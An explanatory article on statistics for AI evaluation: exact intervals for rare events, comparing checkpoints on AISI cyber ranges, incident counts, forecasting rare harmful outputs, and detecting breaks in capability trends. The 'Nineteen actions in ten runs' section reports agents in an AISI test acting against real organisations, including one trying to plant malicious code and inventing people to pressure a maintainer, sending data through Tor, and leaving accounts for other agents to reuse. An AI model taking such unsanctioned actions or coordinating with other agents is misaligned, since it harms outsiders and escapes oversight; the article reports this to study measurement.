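Zaharia and Zou did not defend the strongest reading of their original study. Zaharia confirmed that they were not suggesting OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse. Zou told Fortune that their main message was that changes in behaviour happen and need continuous monitoring, and in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* he said it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss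 of capability, since an application may break if its prompts stop working. The difference matters most for the remedy, because a customer may be able to fix a changed format with a new prompt or a line of code, but can recover a lost capability only by switching to another model.

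## When there are only a handful of events

A tester can run more tasks to measure a success rate more precisely, but someone watching for deleted files, leaked passwords or attacks on outsiders may have only a few events, or none. The bell-curve formulas don't work with such small numbers. Exact calculations do, and most need only a calculator.

### What zero events rule out

Suppose an agent completes 100 test runs without deleting a file it should have kept. If it makes this mistake in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is 37% for an agent with a true rate of 1%, so a clean record is quite compatible with such a rate. For a rate of 5%, it is only 0.6%. To find the highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, we set the chance of a clean record equal to 5%:

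(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 100 runs it gives 3%, compared with an exact answer of 2.95%. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many clean runs, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. An agent with exactly that rate would still delete about 100 files a day if people used it a million times a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the more extreme example of a chat model for which one in every 100 million prompts is a harmful request that it usually fails to refuse. A million test prompts would most likely include none of these, but ten billion prompts from users would include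 about a hundred.

The rule also shows that a rise from zero can mean little. If the old version of an agent deleted no files in 100 runs and the new version deletes files in two of 100, the new rate of 2% is within the range consistent with the old record. An exact test comparing the two versions gives a p-value of 0.50.

### Why the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval for a rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no events in 100 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 runs cannot prove the behaviour impossible. With one event in 20 runs, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%.

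These absurd results all occur because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. When a tester happens to see fewer events than usual, both the rate and its estimated error come out too low, so the interval is centred too low and is too narrow.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, drawing the model's true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation under the same assumptions gives about 77% for ten questions and 50% for three. The bootstrap also did poorly. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, so it can never produce an event if the record contains none.

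For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate rather than the observed one. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after s successes and f failures the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which is built into most statistical software.

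For three successes in ten attempts, this is Beta(4, 8). Its mean is 4/12, or 33%, and cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves an interval from 11% to 61%. The table compares this interval with other 95% intervals, including the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, but is usually wider than necessary.

| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
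|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% |
| Beta with an even prior | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% |

The 0.2% in the table comes entirely from the prior, since a record with no events contains no evidence against a rate of zero. This becomes a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. With no events in 100 runs, the Bayesian interval starts at 0.025%, or one in 4,000, so it excludes a true rate of one in a million. An even prior is reasonable for benchmark accuracy, but a tester looking for rare events should report only the upper limit or choose a prior concentrated near zero.

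### Two checkpoints on one attack range

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

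The completion rate doubled from three in ten to six in ten, but the usual formulas are unreliable with so few attempts. Fisher's exact test avoids them by treating the total number of completions, nine in 20 attempts, as given. If the two checkpoints were equally good, any nine of the 20 attempts were equally likely to be the successful ones, which gives 167,960 possible combinations. The first checkpoint has exactly three completions in 25,200 of these and fewer than three in another 5,860. The probability of a result at least this favourable to the newer checkpoint is therefore 31,060/167,960, or 18.5%. Including equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this to 37%.

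The p-value is 0.37, so an improvement is plausible but far from proven by these attempts. Since the first checkpoint completed the task three times, the newer one would have needed nine completions in ten attempts for a p-value below 0.05, because eight would have given 0.07.

A Bayesian comparison appears to give stronger evidence of a change. With uniform priors, the first checkpoint's rate follows Beta(4, 8) and the second's Beta(7, 5), and the probability that the second rate is higher is 90%. But this calculation treats the two rates as unrelated beforehand and gives no weight to the possibility that they are equal, although two checkpoints of one model should have a lot in common. Fisher's test tends to err in the other direction, and Bowyer and colleagues found it overly cautious in small samples. The Bayesian 95% interval for the change runs roughly from a fall of 12 percentage points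 to a rise of 60, so ten attempts per checkpoint can establish little.

On AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", the first checkpoint never succeeded and the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The April post does not give the number of attempts the first checkpoint made. If it made ten, the p-value for this range alone is 0.21, and an exact test combining both ranges gives 0.07. A second consistent result strengthens the evidence considerably, even when neither result is convincing alone.

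AISI also recorded how far each attempt got. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones". Comparing the steps completed in each attempt would use more of the data, because it distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 5.

### Comparing two counts

Incidents in use seldom come with a list of successful and failed attempts. A company may know only that there were two harmful deletions in March and six in April, with about the same amount of use in each month. If the rate per use did not change, each of the eight incidents was equally likely to fall in either month, like a coin toss. Eight tosses give two heads or fewer 14% of the time, so a rise from two to six is weak evidence that the rate increased.

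After a month with no incidents, k incidents in the next month have a probability of 1/2ᵏ of all falling in that month by chance. This is 1/16 for four incidents and 1/32, or 3.1%, for five. It therefore takes five incidents to pass a 5% test that looks only for a rise, and six for one that looks for changes in either direction. The number needed grows with the earlier count:

| Incidents before | Incidents after needed for p < 0.05, testing only for a rise |
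|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 |

Such a test has little power. Even if the true rate jumps from almost zero to five incidents a month, the next month has only a 56% chance of containing five or more.

Each incident is like a fair coin flip between the two months only if exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, is the same in both. If use doubled in the second month, each incident had a two-thirds chance of falling in that month even if the underlying rate had not changed. After a month with no incidents, it would then take eight incidents to pass the test instead of five.

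A p-value doesn't show how much the rate has risen. For that, a tester can calculate an interval for the rate ratio, the later rate divided by the earlier one:

1. Take the share of all incidents that fell in the later period. For a rise from two to six, this is 6/8, or 75%.
2. Calculate an exact interval for that share. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 6 of 8 runs from 35% to 97%.
3. Convert each limit π into a ratio, π/(1 − π). This gives 0.54 and 30.
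4. If exposure changed, divide both limits by the ratio of the later exposure to the earlier.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a rate that has nearly halved to one 30 times as high. For a rise from zero incidents to five, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the rate ratio is 1.2, and there is no upper limit. The five incidents are evidence that the rate has risen, but the rise could be as small as 20%.

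With larger counts, a shorter formula is accurate enough. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about √(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the two counts. For 100 incidents in each period, the 95% interval runs from 24% below the estimated ratio to 32% above it. For two and six incidents, the formula gives an interval from 0.6 to 15, so it badly understates the upper limit. (The rate ratio compares two periods; researchers who study causes compare a rate with what it would have been without the cause.)

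### How prior odds change the verdict

Two people can look at the same five incidents and reasonably disagree about whether anything has changed. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of a rise after seeing the data = odds beforehand × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the rate rose, divided by their probability if it didn't. If five incidents occur over two periods with equal exposure and the rate didn't change, the probability that all five fall in the second period is 1/32. If the rate rose tenfold, each incident has a 10/11 probability of falling in the second period, and the probability that all five do is 0.62. The Bayes factor for a tenfold rise is therefore 0.62 × 32, or about 20. For a doubling, it is only 4.2, because a doubling would usually leave some of the five incidents in the first period.

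| Chance of a rise beforehand | Afterwards, if the rise would be a doubling | Afterwards, if it would be tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 95% |
| 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% |

The top row might suit a company that gave its agent new permissions on the day between the two periods, and the bottom row an ordinary day with no known update. The Bayes factor is at most 32, whatever the size of the rise, so someone who starts out thinking a rise is 1% likely can end up at no more than 24%. That person would be wrong to read "p = 0.03" as a 97% chance of a rise.

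The prior also explains why AISI's readers may sensibly believe that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is better. Developers usually keep training a model to improve it, so an improvement was likely before the test. Three completions against six can multiply the odds of a difference by at most 2.5, whatever completion rates one assumes. Anyone who believes in the improvement mainly because of the prior should say so, since the ten new attempts added little evidence.

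### Nineteen actions in ten runs

These calculations assume that incidents occur independently. This is often untrue for agents, because one agent with a bad plan can take many harmful actions to carry it out. If five incidents follow a month with none, and all five came from one run, they count as one event, and the chance that it fell in the second month was 1/2 instead of 1/32.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July with seven models. The models had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI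 found no evidence of real harm.

AISI catalogued 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* (2026) described them as "19 distinct instances", but AISI's own account says that the cases "were not separate incidents" and came mostly from one sustained effort by one agent. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs. The choice of what to count changes the comparison between the models:

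| Unit | Mythos 5 (43 runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol (35 runs) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 17 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Runs with at least one action | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

The run is the better unit to count, because an agent starts each run fresh but its many actions within a run are connected. Counting runs makes the evidence ten times weaker, though it still suggests that the models differ.

Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If only four of Mythos 5's nine runs had gone wrong on their own and the other five had been influenced by them, the p-value would be about 0.37. The totals alone don't show how many runs were independent, so someone would have to read each run to see which agents were influenced by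 earlier ones.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs, or about nine each. By the exact version of the rule of three, zero events in nine runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 28%. AISI's data therefore do not show that any of these models is safe under the same conditions.

If all 122 runs were independent, a Wilson interval for the share of runs that go wrong would run from 4.5% to 14%. This interval covers only chance variation in this set of tests, with this mix of models. AISI also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

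When results come in groups, a tester can model the grouping. Bowyer and colleagues give each group its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate. The number of successes in each group then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which has more very high and very low counts than independent results would produce. In their simulations of grouped questions, only this method's intervals contained the true value about as often as intended at every sample size. For agents, a group could be runs that share accounts, files or a misconfigured prompt.

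### Why public incident counts mislead

AISI reported its 10 runs along with the 112 in which nothing similar happened. Most public counts of AI incidents have no such denominator. The number of incidents that reach the public depends on four things:

expected reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share noticed × share disclosed

Of the factors that determine the number of public reports, only incidents per use describes the systems' behaviour. If use doubles and the share of incidents that companies notice triples, public reports rise sixfold with no change in behaviour. A jump from two reports in one quarter to 12 in the next would give a one-sided p-value of 0.006. Rejecting chance as the explanation would be correct, but the rise would come entirely from more use and better monitoring.

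Noticing an incident can depend on luck. AISI had no system for monitoring its evaluation as it ran, and it discovered its own case because an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, which triggered a general security alert. AISI has since begun building a monitoring system and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Better monitoring will probably raise future counts, and the audit may add incidents to months that previously had none recorded.

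Disclosures also tend to cluster. AISI published its report soon after OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents of their own. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* covered breaches in tests dating back to April, and in September Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* mentioned a fourth Anthropic case. Sorted by publication date, these reports show a sudden rise in AI attacks in the summer, partly because companies found or disclosed older incidents only then. One company's disclosure may have led others to search their records.

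More capable agents may well have made such incidents more common, but the number of press reports can't show by how much. To measure the increase, companies would have to date each incident by when it happened, publish the number of runs, and search old logs with the same methods they use on new ones.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A test with no failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. A 1 in 10,000 chance that it would comply with the riskiest request is more worrying than a 1 in a trillion chance, even though the test shows no failures in either case.

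Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast what will happen with many more requests. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and then assume that in the upper tail

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

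This is a straight line with a negative slope a, fitted to the ten highest scores in the test and extended to rarer queries. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study rare events such as severe floods and storms. It shows that the highest values from many different distributions behave in one of three standard ways. One of these, the Gumbel type, corresponds to a straight line.

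In terms of probabilities, the assumption means that the number of zeros in p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the line continues as follows:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
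| 100 (tested) | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 32% |

A model that looks safe in a test of 1,000 queries could therefore receive a query in deployment that produces a harmful answer about one time in three. The forecast can also give the total risk from many unlikely failures. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

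Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

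The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can tilt it.

Most of these tests also used a stand-in for harm, the probability of a single specific sentence, because a computer can calculate it in one step. But a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, the team repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that test, 75% of the time, the forecast correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

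The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two differ, and they note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would take six.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast failed on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This shows that the problem is not confined to one model, but the eleven failures are not independent, because the models came from two families and the prompts from one collection.

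Their analysis divides the error into three parts:

- **Noise** from the few scores used to fit the line. With the usual way of placing the points, it makes forecasts too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.
- **Curvature**, when the tail is not a straight line. The forecast is too low if the scores climb faster than the line, and too high if they climb more slowly.
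- **Missing kinds of input**, when a dangerous type of query is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. This always pushes the forecast too low.

Statistics cannot solve the last problem. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts would contain no such attack about 87% of the time, while a deployment with 891 prompts would almost certainly contain at least one. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts are only weakly related to how it responds to these attacks, no formula applied to those scores can predict its response.

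Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a safeguard, because a model whose failures are easy to forecast can still be dangerous. In one trial without the safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

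Other researchers have worked on measuring the elicitation probabilities themselves. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes comply with. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

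Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples every time. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, then sample answers from that version. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an event. The total weight divided by the number of samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

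They also found that rewording a request can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability with Llama 3.1 8B was about one in 7 million for the original wording and about one in 700 for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk.

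With these estimates, Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the highest risk among held-back paraphrases. But they had split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so many held-back paraphrases were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the test set. The held-back set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Predicting risk under these conditions is much easier than forecasting it for new kinds of request at a thousand times the scale.

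*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to estimate single rare probabilities and suggests using the estimates as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues. Better inputs would reduce the noise in the fit, but the forecast would still not cover kinds of query that are missing from the test set.

In an evaluation history, near misses can reveal a change before any harm occurs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a measure of how close a model is to misbehaving. A tester could also put the same queries to each new version and compare the elicitation probabilities query by query, which needs no extrapolation. Comparing two forecasts is much less precise, since each can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

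Outsiders have fewer options because building the unsafe version, as Angell and colleagues do, requires the model's parameters, and companies do not release those of their leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's outputs. The paper applies it to ten open models and two leading commercial ones, but only to measure their excessive use of computing resources, which is easier to measure than deception or sabotage. For most other behaviours, outsiders have to sample repeatedly. By the rule of three, they need about 30,000 answers to a single query, all free of the behaviour, to show that the query's elicitation probability is below one in 10,000.

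## Has the pace of progress changed? Breaks in a trend across successive models

New AI models usually score higher than old ones, so disputes about successive models mostly concern how fast scores are rising. Since 2024, several groups have reported that progress has sped up. Their evidence comes from short histories because few models advance the frontier (the best performance available at a given time).

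A trend break, a change in the slope of a series, takes longer to detect than a shift in its level. If a capability index goes from rising 6 points a year to rising 14, a model released three months later will be only 2 points above the old trend line, and a single model's score can easily be wrong by that much. After a year the gap is 8 points, but by then only a handful of new models may have set a record.

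### A line with a bend

Researchers often fit trends to the logarithm of capability, because steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line. The simplest model of a trend break is a line that bends once:

log capability = a + b·t, before the break

log capability = a + b·t + c·(t − τ), after the break

Here t is the date, τ is the break date, b is the old pace and b + c is the new one. If c is zero, there is no break. With logarithms to base 2 and time in years, a capability that doubles every seven months has a pace of 12/7, or about 1.7. If it starts doubling every four months, the pace becomes 3, so c is about 1.3.

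The economist Gregory Chow published the usual test for a break in 1960. For a date chosen in advance, the tester fits one line to all n models, then separate lines to the models before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the tester has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2) / (RSS₂/(n − 4))

RSS₁ is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the single line, and RSS₂ is the same sum for the two lines. Because the two lines don't have to meet, a sudden jump can also produce a large F.

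Suppose ten models appear at three-month intervals and score 1, 1, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13, 17 and 18 on a logarithmic index. The scores rise by about 2 points per release, with about a point of noise. Now suppose the tenth model had scored 22 instead of 18. A tester who tries every break date with at least three models on each side gets these results:

| | Tenth model scores 18 | Tenth model scores 22 |
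|---|---|---|
| Points per release, single line | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Best break date | After the fifth model | After the seventh model |
| Points per release before the break | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Points per release after the break | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Largest F | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| p-value for a single date chosen in advance | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Raising one model's score by four points moves the apparent break by six months and makes the pace seem to have more than doubled. The slope of 4.5 comes from only three models, and the first and last models in a short series have the most influence on the slope. If an eleventh model then scores 20, which is back on the old trend, the largest F falls to 1.4 and the evidence for an acceleration disappears.

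### Why the best-looking date needs a stricter test

The p-value of 0.02 is misleading because the tester tried five dates and reported the best one, which adds false alarms as daily testing does. For a single date, the 5% threshold for F is 5.1. A Bonferroni correction for five dates raises it to 10.9, which is too strict because the five tests share most of their data. The correct threshold lies between 5.1 and 10.9, and so does the observed F of 7.3, so these two limits don't settle whether the result is significant.

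The tester can find out by simulating a world with no break:

1. Fit a single line to the real data and keep the residuals, the distances of the models from the line.
2. Create an artificial series by adding randomly drawn residuals to the line.
3. Scan all the allowed dates in that series and record the largest F.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as high as the real one.

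Someone who picks a date by looking at a chart and then tests only that date has the same problem, which is harder to correct for because nobody knows how many dates they would have considered.

### A break in research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used such a scan to study how well models design experiments. Its benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run can use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor.

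The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the score in half the expert's computing time. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares only the final results.

The analysis covered 17 leading models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn scanned every release date with at least three models on each side and compared the largest F with the largest F from each of 3,000 artificial series. The third row of the table shows the p-value that the standard formula would give for a date chosen in advance.

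| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Best break date | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value if the date had been chosen in advance | 0.00003 | 0.008 |
| p-value from the simulation | Below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 months after | 14.6 months throughout |

Accounting for the search raises the p-value for a break in the performance multiplier about fifteenfold, which removes the evidence for that break. The break in the compute multiplier is large enough that the evidence for it remains after the same adjustment.

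The date and the new pace are less certain than the break itself. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the scan on 1,000 random redraws of the tasks and runs. The break fell on 11 December, the release date of GPT-5.2, in 48% of the draws, and on the release of GPT-5.4, about three months later, in another 20%. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 6.6 to 54 months before the break and 1.7 to 5.0 months after it. Leaving out the two newest models lengthened the typical doubling time after the break only from 2.7 to 3.0 months, so this result depends less on its last points than the ten-model example does. But it also cut the share of draws with a clear break to 82%, compared with at least 91% for every other variation they tried.

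The two measures disagree partly because they scale differently. Researchers, human or AI, tend to make slower gains late in a run, so a model with a slightly better final result may have matched the expert's score much earlier. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a 1% better final result went with a compute multiplier a little under 2% higher. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, it went with one about 8% higher. Steady progress in final results can therefore look like an acceleration when measured by the compute multiplier. That multiplier is still more useful for estimating how much computing an AI researcher would save, but the break in December 2025 does not show that the quality of the models' research began to improve faster.

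### A detector with many false alarms

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range for a long trend, because leading models soon solve nearly all of it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The work was a collaboration between Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind. They assume that

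score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so on a benchmark with an α of 2, a model one year ahead of that one would score 75%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take.

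Ho and colleagues look for an acceleration by fitting a broken line to the record-setting models and letting the computer choose the break date. They declare an acceleration if the ratio of the new slope to the old one exceeds a threshold, without using a significance test. In the ten-model example with a last score of 22, the ratio is 2.3, so a threshold of two would give a false alarm.

They tested the detector on artificial histories in which capability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

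In histories with no acceleration, the detector gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on noise and record length. The paper reports the delay before detection but not the share of accelerations missed. That share matters because, with a threshold of two, a single check will miss an exact doubling of the pace half the time if the estimated ratio is equally likely to be too high or too low.

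With so many false alarms, an alarm is weak evidence of a real acceleration. Even if the detector never missed one, an alarm would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

On real data from 2023 onwards, the best break date was April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of two. Adding the sparser data from earlier years gave a ratio of about 1.7, with a break in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* calls the result "a potential acceleration", which is fair given the false alarm rate.

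### How much one early model matters

Epoch AI now publishes these estimates on a different scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fits separate trend lines to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and to earlier kinds of model. In data downloaded on 1 September 2026, it found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024, and by 6 points a year among the other models between March 2023 and February 2025.

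The slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4, which set the first record in the series, at 126.2 in March 2023. Nearly a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. The other nine records fall between February 2024 and February 2025. Fitting a line to those nine gives 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, which reduces the ratio of the faster rate to the slower one from 2.2 to 1.3.

A good reason to keep GPT-4 in the fit is that leaving it out also discards a year in which the record barely moved. But with GPT-4 included, a straight line poorly describes the period before reasoning models. Much of the speed-up may have come in early 2024, several months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and the break found by Ho and colleagues also suggests this. Those models also brought a jump, as Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for the others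 on the day they appeared. It is hard to tell from ten records in one series and 13 in the other how much reasoning models raised the pace and how much they simply raised the level.

The 13 reasoning records stay within about two points of a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. The ECI therefore shows little sign of the break that Jaffe and Sherburn found in December 2025. When they plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of the date, the break remained (p = 0.003). On their measure, experimental skill began to rise faster relative to general capability, which kept rising at a steady pace.

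### Three doubling times from METR

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures capability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is the time a skilled human needs. METR first published the trend in 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and updated its set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The two publications give three widely quoted doubling times:

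| Publication | First year in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Every model in the table's third row also counts towards the second, so the difference between the two rows shows only that growth was slower in 2023 than afterwards. This is not enough to conclude that progress sped up twice. A single break in early 2024 would produce the same pattern. So would a pace that rose smoothly throughout, because any later starting year would then give a shorter doubling time.

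Choosing the starting year after seeing the data is also a hidden search for a break date. A researcher who tries 2022, 2023 and 2024 and reports the fastest trend has made three comparisons. Later starting years leave less data. If models appear at a constant rate, halving the period makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because there are fewer points and they span less time. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's earlier suggestion of a faster trend since 2024 rested on only six models. The post treats the 2026 update as confirmation.

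The first row isn't fully comparable with the others either, because METR did not re-estimate the models from before 2023 with the new tasks, and it says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. The estimates are most uncertain for the newest models, which also have the most influence on a short trend. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks and 2.3 times the estimate on the new ones. METR has also since revised some recent estimates.

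Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as about five hours. By the end of 2026, the horizon would reach about 19 hours at the long-run growth rate, 42 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 115 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The post describes a median forecast of 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend because of doubt about which rate applied.

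### Acceleration or plateau

Predicting new data is a better test of a trend than fitting past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves this way on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

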